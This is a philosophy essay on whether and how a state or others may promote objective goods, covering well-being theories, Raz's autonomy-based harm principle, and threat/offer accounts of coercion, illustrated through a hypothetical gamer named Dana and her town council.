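# Coercing, manipulating and enabling as ways of promoting objective goods

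## Objective goods and the means of promoting them

An objective good is something that makes a person's life go better whether or not she wants it. Knowledge, friendship and achievement are the usual examples. If such goods exist, it is a further question whether a government, a parent or a friend may force her towards them, trick her, pay her, argue with her, or only put them within her reach. Political philosophers have asked this mostly about the state. Joseph Raz and Joseph Chan draw the line roughly between forcing people into valuable lives and making such lives available or attractive. Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), held that a government should help its citizens to be autonomous, or part authors of their own lives, and that it may coerce them only to prevent harm. Chan holds that a state may promote widely recognised goods, mainly without coercion. Whether they draw it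 in the right place depends first on what it means for a thing to be good for someone who does not want it, and then on what coercion, manipulation and the offering of options are.

### What makes a life go well

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is good *for* a person, as distinct from what is morally good or beautiful. They usually sort theories of well-being into three families, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry is a good guide to all of them. Hedonists think well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists think it consists in getting what one wants. Each view faces a well-known objection. Against hedonism, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give its user whatever experiences she liked for the rest of her life, without her knowing she was on it. She could believe she had written a great novel when she had written nothing,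 and many people think she would be missing something. Against the simplest desire theories, Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but produces a strong craving for itself every morning. If every satisfied desire adds to well-being, a person has good reason to start taking it. Neither objection is decisive. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure when they value things other than pleasure, so the intuition about the machine reflects a useful habit and is poor evidence against hedonism. Desire theorists can give priority to a person's desires about her life as a whole, which for most people include a desire not to be an addict.

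Objective-list theorists, the third family, take such cases at face value. They hold that some things benefit people, but not because people want or enjoy them. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, gives loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure as examples. Fletcher, in *Objective list theories*, points out that the list could have a single entry, since the core of the theory is its denial that well-being depends on desire. An obvious complaint is that a list does not explain why these things belong on it and others do not. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, answers with a test for whether a thing belongs: most people want it most of the time; those who get it welcome it even when they had not wanted it; the satisfaction lasts; people can come to see a benefit in it that they had overlooked; and they miss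 it badly once it is gone. On his account, friendship and other affectionate ties, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health pass. He doubts that pleasure does, because it seldom lasts.

The most important objection to such a theory for what follows is that it alienates people from their own lives. It seems odd to tell a woman that something is good for her when she neither wants nor enjoys it. Reichlin replies that most reasonable people come to value the goods on his list once they have tried them. He accepts that a few may never take to one good or another, but denies that this makes it any less good. His test therefore supports a fair amount of confidence about people in general and rather less about any particular person. A hybrid theory, which Parfit discussed and Raz also explored, concedes more to the objection. It holds that certain goods benefit people for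 reasons independent of desire and pleasure, but only when those people want or enjoy them.

A closely related view is called "perfectionism". Hurka (2021), in *Perfectionism*, distinguishes a broad sense, in which perfectionists simply list objective goods, from a narrow one, in which they ground those goods in human nature. On the narrow version, knowledge is good for people because reasoning is part of what they are, and knowing things develops that capacity. This version offers a deeper explanation, but its defenders must say which human properties count and why developing them is good. Reichlin prefers to do without the narrow version. Neither version implies that there is a single best life. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) entry explains, people differ in talent and temperament, and some goods may be roughly equal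 or impossible to rank, so a scholar and an athlete can both live very well. Both versions are views about well-being and are separate from perfectionism about politics.

### From "good for her" to "I may bring it about"

Dana, a hypothetical woman, spends her evenings on a game that works much like gambling and no longer plays the cello, which she once loved. Suppose objective-list theorists are right that playing music is better for her than the game, even if she has no wish to go back to it. A hedonist might agree if the cello would please her more, and a desire theorist might agree if she would choose it on reflection. The objective-list theorist's claim depends on neither condition.

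Logically, a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so it takes further steps to conclude what other people should do about Dana's evenings. A person could hold both a highly elitist view of what makes lives go well and a strict liberal view that forbids every kind of paternalistic interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being adds that, on some readings, John Stuart Mill came close to holding both.

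In a 1989 article, Jeremy Waldron, a critic of Raz, identified the earliest of the missing steps. If an ideal is unworthy, a person has a reason not to choose it as her own, but Waldron wrote that it is "not at all clear" that anyone else has a reason to discourage her from choosing it. If the game is a poor way to spend an evening, Dana has a reason to stop, but her neighbour may not have a reason to make her stop, or even to mention it.

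Waldron's remark seems too strong if it is read as a claim about every sort of reason. An old friend who knows what the cello meant to Dana surely has some reason to ask whether she ever thinks of playing again. Denying this would mean holding that a person's good gives reasons only to that person, a form of egoism that few people on either side of the argument accept. The remark is a better objection to the hasty inference from "the game is bad for her" to "others have a duty to get her off it". It also shows that the friend's reason depends on a premise that the list of goods does not supply, which is that people should care about how well others live as well as about their own lives. Perfectionist moral theories, or at least the plausible ones, include that premise.

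Even if the friend does have a reason, it doesn't settle which means she may use. A neighbour may have an excellent reason to want Dana's roses watered but no right to climb her fence to do it. Some perfectionists would say that Dana owes it to *herself* to use her talent, but that doesn't settle the question either. Many people resist the idea of duties to oneself because they fear that it invites interference, but Dana could have such a duty without anybody else being permitted to enforce it.

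Another problem is how much interference can achieve. Immanuel Kant thought that nobody can have a duty to perfect another person, because each has to do it for herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on perfectionism accepts this point but warns against overstating it. One person cannot compel another to develop all her capacities or to enter into a real friendship, but can help create conditions that make these things likely. Some philosophers go further and argue that an activity improves a person's life only if she endorses its value, a claim known as the endorsement constraint. If they are right, an hour of compulsory cello would do Dana no good while she thought it worthless. The constraint is a strong objection to her town forcing her to play the cello, but a much weaker one to its taking away the game, since that could rid her evening of something bad even if it added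 nothing good. The constraint also has little bearing on people who start an activity reluctantly and are glad a month later, as Reichlin expects with most objective goods.

### State perfectionism and neutralism

State perfectionism is the view that a state may promote valuable ways of life because they are valuable. In the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics' *Perfectionism* (2022), Franz Mang and Joseph Chan list familiar policies that perfectionists defend on this ground: subsidies for museums, public libraries, support for athletics, nature conservation, and teaching about the harm of recreational drugs. Perfectionists today generally do not ask the state to promote a religion.

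Neutralism is the view that a state may not justify its actions by ranking ways of life as better or worse. Its defenders have worded it in several ways. Some would forbid the state to promote the good unless the people under its authority consent. Others ask only for a consensus in society, but then a state whose citizens nearly all share a religion could promote that religion and still count as neutral. Others forbid officials to justify the state's actions in public by appealing to views of the good life about which reasonable people disagree. A government could still favour one church on the ground that doing so keeps the peace, so some neutralists add that the state must not pursue neutral ends by promoting some permissible ways of life over others.

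In the version of neutralism that looks to justifications, objections to a policy depend on the reasons for it, not on how coercive it is. If Dana's town banned the game because its makers cheat their customers, a neutralist could accept the ban. If the town opened a music school because playing the cello is a better way to live than gambling, a neutralist would object, even though nobody has to attend. The objection would lapse if the town opened the school because enough residents had asked for lessons.

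Neutralists can accept that the cello is better than the game. The more careful of them grant the perfectionist's theory of value, at least for argument's sake, but hold that a state would still act illegitimately if it relied on that theory. Perfectionists usually presume that the state may promote what is good, but evidence of failure or abuse can defeat that presumption. Some can even accept limited neutrality. If reason cannot rank the cello above chess, a perfectionist town could stay neutral between the two and still favour both over the game.

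### What Dana's town could do

Suppose, then, that the council wants Dana and people like her to spend fewer evenings on the game and more on something like music. It has at least these means, from the most forceful to the least:

1. It bans the game.
2. It taxes the game, so that Dana can go on playing at a higher price.
3. It subsidises cello lessons that a local teacher already gives. This is *making attractive*: lowering the cost or raising the appeal of an option that people already have.
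4. It runs a campaign that exaggerates the game's dangers.
5. It runs an accurate campaign about them.
6. It opens a music school where there was none. This is *enabling*: making a valuable option available to people who may decline it and be no worse off.
7. It does nothing.

One list of this kind that public health officials know is the "intervention ladder", published in 2007 by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body. The version in its *Ethics tools for decision makers* runs from doing nothing to removing choice altogether, with each step more intrusive than the one below. In local government, Hampshire County Council's *Archived decisions* include the ladder as an appendix, with taxes on cigarettes among the ways to "guide choice through disincentives".

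The ladder has also drawn criticism that applies to Dana's list. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) objects that the ladder assumes people have most autonomy when nobody intervenes, and proposes a two-sided ladder on which interventions can raise autonomy as well as lower it. If Dana's town has nowhere to learn an instrument, a music school would plausibly raise her autonomy, in which case doing nothing is not the option that leaves her freest. *Snakes and ladders*, a paper on liberty in public health policy, goes further and argues that the ladder is likely to produce poor decisions. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics itself, in the guide to its 2007 report *Public health*, counts doing nothing as a policy decision that needs a justification like any other.

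The order above is provisional and ranks the means only roughly by force, because force varies within each item as well as between them. A tax of a few pence puts little pressure on Dana, while a tax large enough to price her out of the game is close to a ban. The subsidy and the school raise a different difficulty, because they put no pressure on her as a player but the council pays for them with taxes that residents cannot refuse.

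The exaggerated campaign ranks below the tax because it neither takes an option away from Dana nor raises the price of the game. Ranking the two by deception gives a different order. If the campaign works, Dana gives up the game because of a false belief, whereas the tax changes what she pays without changing her beliefs about the game. Somebody who cares most about Dana's ability to think her choices through may well prefer the tax.

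Disrespect is harder to identify, and philosophers disagree about whether some of these policies involve it. An accurate campaign can still be insulting if its posters describe people who play the game as wasting their lives. A ban aimed at crooked game-makers need not imply anything about the players. To rank the means on a single scale of badness, one would have to know how much force, deception and disrespect each count, which is a large part of what Raz, Chan and their critics disagree about.

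Suppose instead that the council does nothing, and Dana asks an AI assistant how to spend her evening. She never asked the town for such advice. The assistant cannot ban or tax the game, but it can choose which activities to suggest and in what order, and Dana will not see the ones it left out. If it puts the cello first and leaves out the game, is that more like opening a music school or running the campaign that exaggerates?

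## Raz's derivation of the harm principle from autonomy

Raz would have let Dana's town open the music school, but he would have objected to a law that punished her for playing the game. Both verdicts come from the value he placed on personal autonomy. Most people who accept the harm principle, which allows coercion only to prevent harm, want the state to stay out of questions about the good life. Raz accepted the principle but thought the state should concern itself with those questions. In chapters 14 and 15 of *The Morality of Freedom*, he argued that caring about good lives requires a government to limit its use of force.

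### The three conditions of autonomy

*Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* (Burra 2016) explains that Raz used "autonomy" both for an achievement, a life that someone has shaped through her own decisions over the years, and for the capacity to live such a life. The capacity is valuable only because using it is valuable. Much of Raz's political theory still concerns the capacity, because other people can supply or destroy the conditions for it but cannot live a person's life for her.

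To be autonomous, a person needs the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation by others.

Raz used two imaginary people to show what an adequate range of options is. The Man in the Pit is trapped with enough food and water to stay alive, but he can decide only trivial things, such as whether to eat now or a little later. The Hounded Woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. All her decisions matter, since a mistake could kill her, and she can think only about how to survive. Neither is autonomous, because autonomy requires some choices with large and lasting consequences, such as whom to befriend and what work to do, and also small ones, such as when to comb one's hair.

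The number of options is therefore a poor guide to whether their range is adequate, because the man in the pit might have thousands of trivial ones. Raz suggested a test of variety instead. The options must let a person exercise, over her whole life, the capacities that human beings have an innate drive to use, such as moving about, imagining and feeling affection. They must also let her leave any of these capacities undeveloped. He added that her choices must not be dominated by the need to protect the life she already has. If a gangster threatens to break a pianist's fingers, the pianist no longer has an adequate range of options, even if the pianist could live happily in some other line of work.

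In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall doubts that the test of variety is demanding enough. An Old Order Amish community seems to pass it, since its members have ways to move about, imagine things and feel affection, but it is not a good example of a society that supports autonomy. Wall also thinks that what a person needs depends on her existing commitments. A man who has built his life around a family farm needs farming to remain possible, even if there are plenty of other jobs. Raz said something similar about people's long-standing projects. On this view, Dana may need somewhere to play music more than a neighbour who never cared for it does.

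Independence concerns what other people do. If the man fell into the pit by accident, he lacks options, but nobody has subjected him to their will. A willing slave may spend his days on worthwhile things he would have chosen anyway, but because he does them on his master's orders, he is not autonomous on Raz's view, however good his options are. A manipulator can also violate someone's independence without removing any of their options.

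### From autonomy to the harm principle

Raz's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Autonomy is part of a good life, at least in societies whose culture supports it.
2. Autonomy has value only when people use it in pursuit of the good.
3. People owe one another the conditions of autonomy, and governments have a duty to help provide them.
4. Anyone who fails in a duty to another person harms that person, even if he leaves her no worse off than she was.
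5. A government may therefore tax people to provide valuable options.
6. Coercion violates a person's independence, and criminal penalties restrict far more than the bad option they target.
7. A government may therefore coerce people only to prevent harm.

The conclusion needs one more assumption to explain why the state may use coercion even against harm, if coercion always reduces autonomy. Raz's answer was that harm interferes with autonomy, so coercion that prevents harm can protect more autonomy than it takes away. Coercion against a worthless but harmless pastime also reduces autonomy, but without this benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* entry, which examines the derivation in detail, calls this the asymmetry argument.

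The resulting principle permits more coercion than John Stuart Mill's. Mill allowed coercion only to prevent harm to others, whereas Raz would sometimes restrict a person's autonomy to give her more autonomy later. A law that makes Dana wear a seat belt probably breaches Mill's principle but could satisfy Raz's.

McDevitt (2016), in *An Argument for Anti-Perfectionism*, challenges even the opening claim about the value of autonomy, arguing that modern liberal societies contain too many cultural perspectives for a consensus on it. Raz's best reply is that the value of autonomy doesn't depend on a consensus. In a country where people have to find their own jobs, homes and partners, someone who cannot choose for herself will do badly, whether or not she values autonomy. This reply works well for most residents of such a country, but it is weaker for the Amish, whose community settles many of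 these questions for them.

### If bad options add nothing, why not remove them?

If autonomy is valuable only when used to pursue the good, and the game is worthless, the town seems to take nothing of value from Dana by getting rid of it. Raz accepted much of this. He wrote that the principle of autonomy "permits and even requires" governments to create valuable opportunities and to eliminate repugnant ones. Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, reads him as holding that the state does not lessen the value of autonomy by removing some bad options, other things being equal. Raz objected to removing them by coercion, so his harm principle lets the town try to get rid of the game but limits the means it may use. The council could refuse to let the game's makers advertise on its buses, and could provide so many better things to do that people lost interest in the game.

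It is less clear that Raz was right about bad options. Wall agrees with him that a man who spends his time counting pebbles on a beach, in the false belief that this is worth doing, gains nothing from it. But Wall thinks that merely having a worthless option can add to a person's autonomy, because she can deliberately turn it down. He also discusses Bernard Williams's version of the painter Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Gauguin wrongs his family, but painting matters so much to him that he may need this option to live on his own terms. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) also concludes that Raz overstated his case, both in tying the value of autonomy to the pursuit of the good and in holding that bad options do not matter to it.

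Raz could reply that Gauguin is pursuing a real good by bad means, so his case does not show that autonomy has value in the pursuit of something worthless. He could also say that life offers so many bad options to turn down that no government needs to preserve any particular one. Dana, for example, could find other ways to waste her evenings. If Raz's critics are right, their objections weaken his claim that governments should eliminate bad options, but not the harm principle, since a town would then have more reason to leave those options alone.

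A more serious problem for the harm principle is that some bad options may *reduce* autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the limits of law compares removing them to cutting off a branch so that the rest of the tree does better. Heavy gamblers often lose the families, jobs and hobbies they care about most. Wall makes a related point about "enticing" options, which people tend to take up once they have them and which can draw them away from their own plans. Dana's game may well be one. Perhaps she never decided to give up the cello, and the game took up one evening after another. If so, the town might leave her more autonomous by taking the game away, and the supposed asymmetry between harmful and worthless options would disappear. According to the encyclopedia entry, laws against gambling would probably have many bad side effects, but that is a practical objection to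 them, and Raz wanted a principled one.

Raz can plausibly reply that an option that destroys people's autonomy is harmful in his sense, so the harm principle already permits coercion against it. But this reply makes the principle less protective than it first appears. Whether Dana's town may ban the game depends on how the game affects its players' autonomy, and a council that was pessimistic enough about how people handle temptation could justify banning a great deal.

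### Harm as a failure of duty

Raz thought that a person can harm someone by leaving her worse off than she should be, as well as by making her worse off than she was. He rejected the common view that only the second counts as harm. Suppose a father spends the money he owes for his daughter's schooling on himself. Raz would say that he has harmed her because he has failed in his duty to her, even though she has no less than she had last year.

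The same reasoning allows the town to tax residents for valuable options such as the music school, even if they will never use it. If residents owe one another an adequate range of options, and the school is part of such a range, then a resident who withholds his share harms the people who would have used the school, and the town prevents that harm by making him pay. This is an ingenious way to reconcile the harm principle with the kind of public spending that people often use it to oppose. But it works only if the school is something residents owe one another. In a town with an orchestra and three choirs, it would be hard to show that anyone lacks an adequate range of options because there is no fourth choir.

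The more general worry is that Raz's notion of harm is too broad for the principle to settle when interference is justified. Tahzib, in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, argues that on Raz's approach the principle explains little or nothing. Many liberals reason that people should be free to believe what they like because beliefs harm nobody. On Raz's approach, they would have to work out what people owe one another before they could call a belief harmless, and by then they would already know whether anyone may interfere, so calling it harmless would only express that conclusion.

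Tahzib shows how flexible this makes the principle by rewriting Raz's argument about the government's duty to provide options. A paternalist could claim that people have an interest in their health, that the government therefore has a duty to make them wear seat belts, and that it harms them if it fails to do so. A medieval inquisitor could claim that people have an interest in salvation, that rulers therefore have a duty to suppress heresy, and that they harm people if they neglect it. Both could then say they respected the harm principle. Tahzib thinks it reasonable to exclude the inquisitor, either because his theory is not even minimally plausible or because it conflicts with the motives behind the principle. But many very different theories would pass either test.

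Raz accepted a good part of this. He wrote that without a moral theory behind it the harm principle lacks "specific concrete content". His best reply is that his theory of autonomy supplies that content, and that he never offered the principle as a starting point. The theory includes a duty to provide people with the conditions of autonomy but no duty to make them use it well, so the town may not punish Dana merely because her evenings are worthless. This seems to meet the charge of emptiness, but the principle is still not much use against an opponent who thinks that people do have a duty to keep one another away from worthless pursuits. Raz would have to argue with that opponent about what duties people have, and appealing to harm would not help him do so.

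Definitions of harm that avoid moral theory also have problems. On one such definition, one person harms another whenever he leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Tahzib imagines a man who buys a coffee to give away, but is tempted by the smell and drinks it himself. The definition implies that he has harmed the person who would have received it. It also implies that a thug who breaks one of his victim's legs does the victim no harm if another thug would otherwise have broken both.

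Joel Feinberg, the American legal philosopher who wrote the fullest modern defence of a harm principle, relied on moral judgements but not on a complete moral theory. He defined harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests and used fifteen maxims to help decide what counts. One of them is that an injury does not count as harm if the victim consents to it. Tahzib thinks such a list could be the best anyone can do, but complains that it doesn't explain what the maxims have in common. He prefers to define harm through a systematic moral theory, as Raz does, and to accept that the harm principle then adds very little. He thinks philosophers would do better to argue directly about the theories, which in Raz's case means arguing about what is wrong with coercion.

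### Prison, a small fine and a block on one game

Raz's claim that criminal penalties are "global and indiscriminate" is easiest to accept about prison. If the town jailed Dana for playing the game, she would lose her job, most of her time with friends and family, and any chance of taking up the cello again, as well as the game.

Many penalties are much more limited. The encyclopedia entry's best example is Jermaine Pennant, an England Under-21 footballer who played a top-division match for Birmingham with an electronic tag under his sock while serving a sentence for a drink-driving offence. He plainly did not lack valuable options. The entry also considers the philosopher Robert Adams's view that serious criminal penalties for smoking would be wrong but higher tobacco taxes would be fine. If a state replaced a heavy tobacco tax with a fine that carried about as much stigma as a parking ticket,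 and even the most persistent offender paid less in fines each year than smokers used to pay in tax, smokers would have more money for other things.

Dana's town could use even more precise measures, such as fining her £5 for each evening she plays the game or ordering her internet provider to block only that game. The block would not affect her money, her liberty or any of her other options.

Raz conceded that not all coercion is as severe as prison, but he doubted that there was any practical way to restrict people's repugnant choices without interfering with their other choices as well. Blocking a single game comes close to restricting one choice while leaving the others alone. Raz could reply that a fine is only as mild as what eventually happens to people who refuse to pay it, and that the block still involves coercion, since the town has to threaten the provider with penalties for ignoring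 the order. Both points are correct, but they apply equally to a tax on the game, which the town would also have to enforce. The provider can easily comply with the order, so it is hard to see how the block is a global invasion of anyone's autonomy.

For small and precise penalties, then, Raz has to rely on independence. He held that coercing someone means treating her as an object, even if the consequences are negligible. He explained that because coercion and manipulation usually reduce people's options or distort their decisions, they have come by social convention to express disregard or even contempt for the victim, whether or not she loses anything. This would explain why a £5 fine might wrong Dana more than a £10 tax. When the town fines her, it condemns how she spends her evenings, which it need not do when it taxes her.

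Raz admitted that the convention has exceptions. Pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car, for example, doesn't insult her. But it is hard to say why the block on Dana's game is an insult and not another exception, especially if she half wants to stop playing. Raz could reply that the pedestrian almost certainly wants to live and has no time to think, whereas Dana has all evening to decide. That difference is real, but it won't separate every case as clearly.

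The encyclopedia entry raises a further problem by comparing Raz with the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen. Dan-Cohen argues in much the same way that slavery, because it usually causes suffering, expresses contempt for a slave's dignity even if the slave is content. But he concludes that the law may punish affronts to dignity even where nobody loses any welfare or freedom of choice. He cites *State v Brown*, in which, on the assumed facts, a man beat his wife when she drank because she had asked him to, hoping it would cure her alcoholism. Dan-Cohen thinks the court was right to convict him, and that the harm principle cannot explain why. If both arguments from convention work, the state may coerce people to prevent some harmless wrongs, which is more than Raz's principle allows. Raz could answer that Brown did harm his wife, because a husband has a duty not to beat his wife even at her request,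 but this answer again depends entirely on a theory of duties.

Another difficulty is that Raz himself held, as Burra notes, that an ideal liberal state, guided by a public morality committed to autonomy, would not insult its citizens by coercing them. A council that came close to this ideal could perhaps fine Dana without insulting her. Raz's best reply is that real councils fall well short of it, and that people who are fined have good reason to be suspicious. This is sensible, but it makes the case against the fine depend on how trustworthy the government is. Wall goes further and argues that most people's dealings with the state are so impersonal that they can treat even wrongful legal restrictions as obstacles to plan around, much like natural ones. That seems hasty, because a woman whom the police stop every week is unlikely to think of them as a natural obstacle.

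The encyclopedia entry concludes that Raz has given good reasons to be very cautious about imprisonment and somewhat cautious about milder coercion, but has not established the harm principle. This seems right for the £5 fine and the block. Critics have attacked Raz's combination of views from both sides. Robert George defends laws against vice, and Jonathan Quong charges Raz with inconsistency.

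### How Mill and Feinberg would oppose the fine

Mill based his harm principle on utility, which raises the question of why a state should never coerce people when that would make them happier. In his book on Mill, John Gray answers that pursuing happiness directly can be self-defeating, and that people may end up happier if the state follows a strict rule against interfering with harmless conduct. A follower of Mill could therefore oppose Dana's fine even if it would do her good, on the ground that officials with the power to impose such fines would do more damage than good in the long run.

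This argument handles small fines better than Raz's does, because the case for the rule doesn't depend on how much any one fine restricts Dana. But it needs evidence about how officials behave, and Gray himself eventually decided that the reconciliation with utility fails. One of his reasons was that Mill's principle protects liberty only until somebody is harmed, so even a trivial harm could justify a severe restriction. If Dana's game occasionally kept a neighbour awake, the principle alone would not stop the town from banning it. Raz handles that case better, because he requires coercion to protect more autonomy than it takes away.

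In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg started from a person's right to govern her own life, which he compared to a nation's sovereignty over its territory. A foreign army violates a border even if it advances only a few yards and repairs the roads. Similarly, the town would violate Dana's sovereignty by fining her £5, however little it cost her and however much better off she would be with the cello. Raz regarded autonomy as a good that governments should promote, and denied that there is a right to it. His view explains why residents might owe one another a music school, which a right to be left alone does not, but Feinberg's explains much more easily why a tiny fine could wrong someone. The belief that people have authority over their own lives also lies behind the common view, which Wall mentions, that a doctor must respect a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment even when the treatment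 would clearly be best for her.

A drawback of sovereignty is that it lets Dana ruin her life if she does so voluntarily. Feinberg limited this by allowing what he called soft paternalism, in which the state steps in only because a choice is not really the person's own. If the makers designed the game to be compulsive, Dana's choice to play might qualify, and he could then accept the block. He could not accept it if she knows what she is doing and plays voluntarily. Feinberg's *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* also raises practical objections: laws about private conduct are awkward and expensive to enforce and have harmful side effects. These objections are strong against sending police into people's homes but much weaker against a cheap, automatic block, so Feinberg would have to oppose the block mainly on the ground that Dana is entitled to waste her evenings.

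## Coercion, threats, offers and the baseline problem

Raz's harm principle restricts coercion, so how much it forbids depends on what counts as coercion. Prison clearly does, but it is less clear that a tax on Dana's game does, or a grant so generous that she could hardly turn it down. Philosophers usually try to decide by asking whether the council is threatening her or making her an offer, assuming that threats can coerce people and offers cannot. This is hard to answer because almost any proposal can look like either.

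### Nozick's account

Robert Nozick's article "Coercion" (1969) set the terms for most later work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry gives a simplified version of his conditions. On that version, the council coerces Dana into giving up the game if and only if:

1. The council aims to keep her from playing.
2. It tells her that if she plays, it will bring about some consequence that makes playing less desirable to her than not playing.
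3. She finds this credible.
4. She does not play.
5. Part of her reason is to make that consequence less likely.

This is narrower than ordinary usage. A tax that the council levied only to pay for road repairs would not coerce Dana, even if it led her to give up the game, because the council would not have intended that. A fine meant to stop her would not coerce her either if she paid it and kept playing. Most theorists agree with Nozick that coercion has to succeed. Others see it as something a coercer does, whether or not it works, and they can point out that a threat may fail only because of the victim's mood that day.

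Nozick also left out physical force. If the council had Dana's internet provider block the game, Dana would have no decision to make, so on his account the council would not be coercing her. Kiener's *Coercion*, an article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts both force and threats as coercion. Anderson's *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (2010) objects more generally to the "pressure" approach that grew out of Nozick's article. Anderson thinks one person coerces another by using a large advantage in power to constrain or alter what the other can do, which fits the block much better.

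A travel agent who supplies holidays only to people who pay makes paying more attractive than not paying, just as a coercer makes complying more attractive than refusing, but the agent does not coerce her customers. To distinguish the two cases, Nozick's followers usually say that coercion requires a threat. Unlike an offer, a threat would make the recipient worse off than she would have been in some baseline situation.

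To apply this test, one splits the proposal into two halves and asks whether the half the recipient likes less would leave her worse off than usual. A robber will hurt a passer-by if she keeps her purse and leave her alone if she hands it over. She likes the first half less, and it leaves her worse off than usual, since people can normally keep their purses without getting hurt, so the robber is threatening her. The travel agent's customer would rather have the holiday than go without, but going without a free holiday is normal, so the agent is making an offer. "Your money or your life" is a threat from a robber but could be an offer from a company that sells a life-saving drug. Some proposals combine a reward and a penalty. For example, the council might pay Dana £10 for going to a cello lesson and fine her £10 for staying at home. Such proposals count as threats on this test, because refusing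 would leave the recipient worse off than usual.

### What normally happens and what ought to happen

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A passer-by both expects to keep her purse and has a right to keep it, so it does not matter in her case which of these "normal" means. It matters a great deal in another of his cases, in which a slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason connected with anything the slave has done. The owner then says that he will not beat him tomorrow if and only if the slave performs some task. Compared with what normally happens, this is an offer. But morality requires the owner not to beat the slave at all, and compared with that it is a threat. It would be very strange to conclude that the owner has not coerced a slave who does the task to escape a beating.

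When the usual course of events differs from the morally required one, Nozick takes whichever the recipient prefers as the baseline. The slave prefers what morality requires, so the owner is threatening him. Now suppose a dealer who usually sells an addict his dose for $20 announces that the addict must pay and also do some disagreeable task. If the dealer morally ought to supply no drugs at all, his proposal is an offer relative to the moral baseline. But the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so the proposal is a threat under Nozick's rule.

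These verdicts are plausible, but it seems arbitrary that preferences should matter only when the baselines diverge. Michael Gorr proposed that they should always decide. But people can want almost anything. A worker might want to be paid without working, and a householder might want free electricity. Gorr's view seems to imply that an employer who threatens to sack the worker for shirking is coercing him, and so is an electricity company that cuts off a householder who won't pay.

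Harry Frankfurt pointed out that what normally happens is not always the right comparison either. When a butcher raises his prices, his customers are worse off than they normally are, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Zimmerman (1981) agrees in *Coercive Wage Offers*, and suggests asking what a customer could have done for herself if the butcher had made no proposal, such as going to another shop. When an AI assistant leaves the game off a list of suggestions, we likewise have to decide which list to compare that one with.

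### Wertheimer's moral baseline

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) gives the most influential account that relies on a moral baseline. On this account, someone makes a threat if he proposes that, unless the recipient complies, he will leave her worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights. The threat coerces her only if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. This requirement excludes trivial threats, and it also involves a moral judgement. A man threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but he would still have a reasonable choice if he were told to commit murder.

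Wertheimer developed the test by studying how American courts treat matters such as contracts, plea bargains and consent to searches, and it suits questions of that kind. If an employer tells a woman to do her job or lose it, her agreement to work is still valid, but if he tells her to sleep with him or lose her job, her agreement is not. The difference seems to be that he has a right to make only the first demand.

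The test is much less useful for deciding what Dana's council may do. Some critics of state perfectionism say the council should not tax the game for people's own good, because the tax would coerce them. But if the tax coerces Dana only when the council has no right to levy it, the critics must first show that the council has no such right, which is what they were using coercion to prove. Zimmerman makes a similar complaint about an older dispute over whether capitalists coerce workers who must choose between a bad job and starvation. Both sides believed they were arguing about freedom, but on a moral account of coercion they would first have to settle whether capitalism is just. Once they had, few people would still care whether to call it coercive.

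A moral baseline also makes it hard to describe justified coercion. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is surely coercing the gunman, though she is within her rights. Zimmerman borrows another example from Daniel Lyons, in which a donor who has supported a college for years threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and is asking for something just, but Zimmerman still thinks this is a coercive threat.

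Defenders of the moral baseline can answer that the concept of coercion serves several purposes. As Kiener explains, some theorists distinguish coercion that wrongfully interferes with a person from coercion that excuses what she did or cancels her consent. A threat to break someone's windows may be a wrongful interference, but it does not excuse him for killing somebody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer himself accepted that different questions call for different baselines. This is a good defence of using a moral baseline in a contract dispute, but anyone who cites coercion as a reason against a policy still needs an account of coercion that does not already assume the policy is wrong.

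### Zimmerman on coercive offers

Zimmerman tried to explain why the slave is coerced without appealing to rights. He kept what normally happens as the baseline and accepted that the slave owner is making an offer, but argued that offers can coerce too. On his view, an offer coerces when the recipient would strongly prefer a feasible alternative to her present situation and the person making the offer actively prevents her from having it. The slave would much rather be free, he could be free, and the owner is stopping him.

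Zimmerman shows why prevention matters by describing two factory owners on an island. One kidnaps a man from the mainland, abandons him on the beach and offers him a terrible job as an alternative to starving. The other had no part in the kidnapping but finds the man first and makes the same offer. The man is equally desperate in both cases. Zimmerman thinks the kidnapper coerces him, while the other owner only exploits him. Feinberg does not require prevention. In his example, a millionaire offers to pay for the treatment that will save a poor woman's child, but only if she has sex with him. Feinberg calls this coercive even though the millionaire caused neither the illness nor the poverty.

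The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coercion suggests that the dispute over coercive offers may be mostly about words, since when someone is kidnapped and then offered a job, the kidnapping seems to be coercive, not the offer. That seems right, so when a council makes an attractive offer, it is useful to ask whether the council first removed an option that people would have preferred.

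Zimmerman probably has not kept rights out of his account altogether, though. An editor of the journal that published his article sent him a pair of cases. In the first, a man steals a car that a woman needs to earn her living, then offers to return it if she does a moderately disagreeable task. In the second, the woman had originally stolen the car from him, and he takes it back before making the same offer. He prevents her from having the car in both cases, but many people will feel that he coerces her only when the car is hers. Zimmerman was unsure about this, and replied that we may have to give up some intuitions to keep a good theory.

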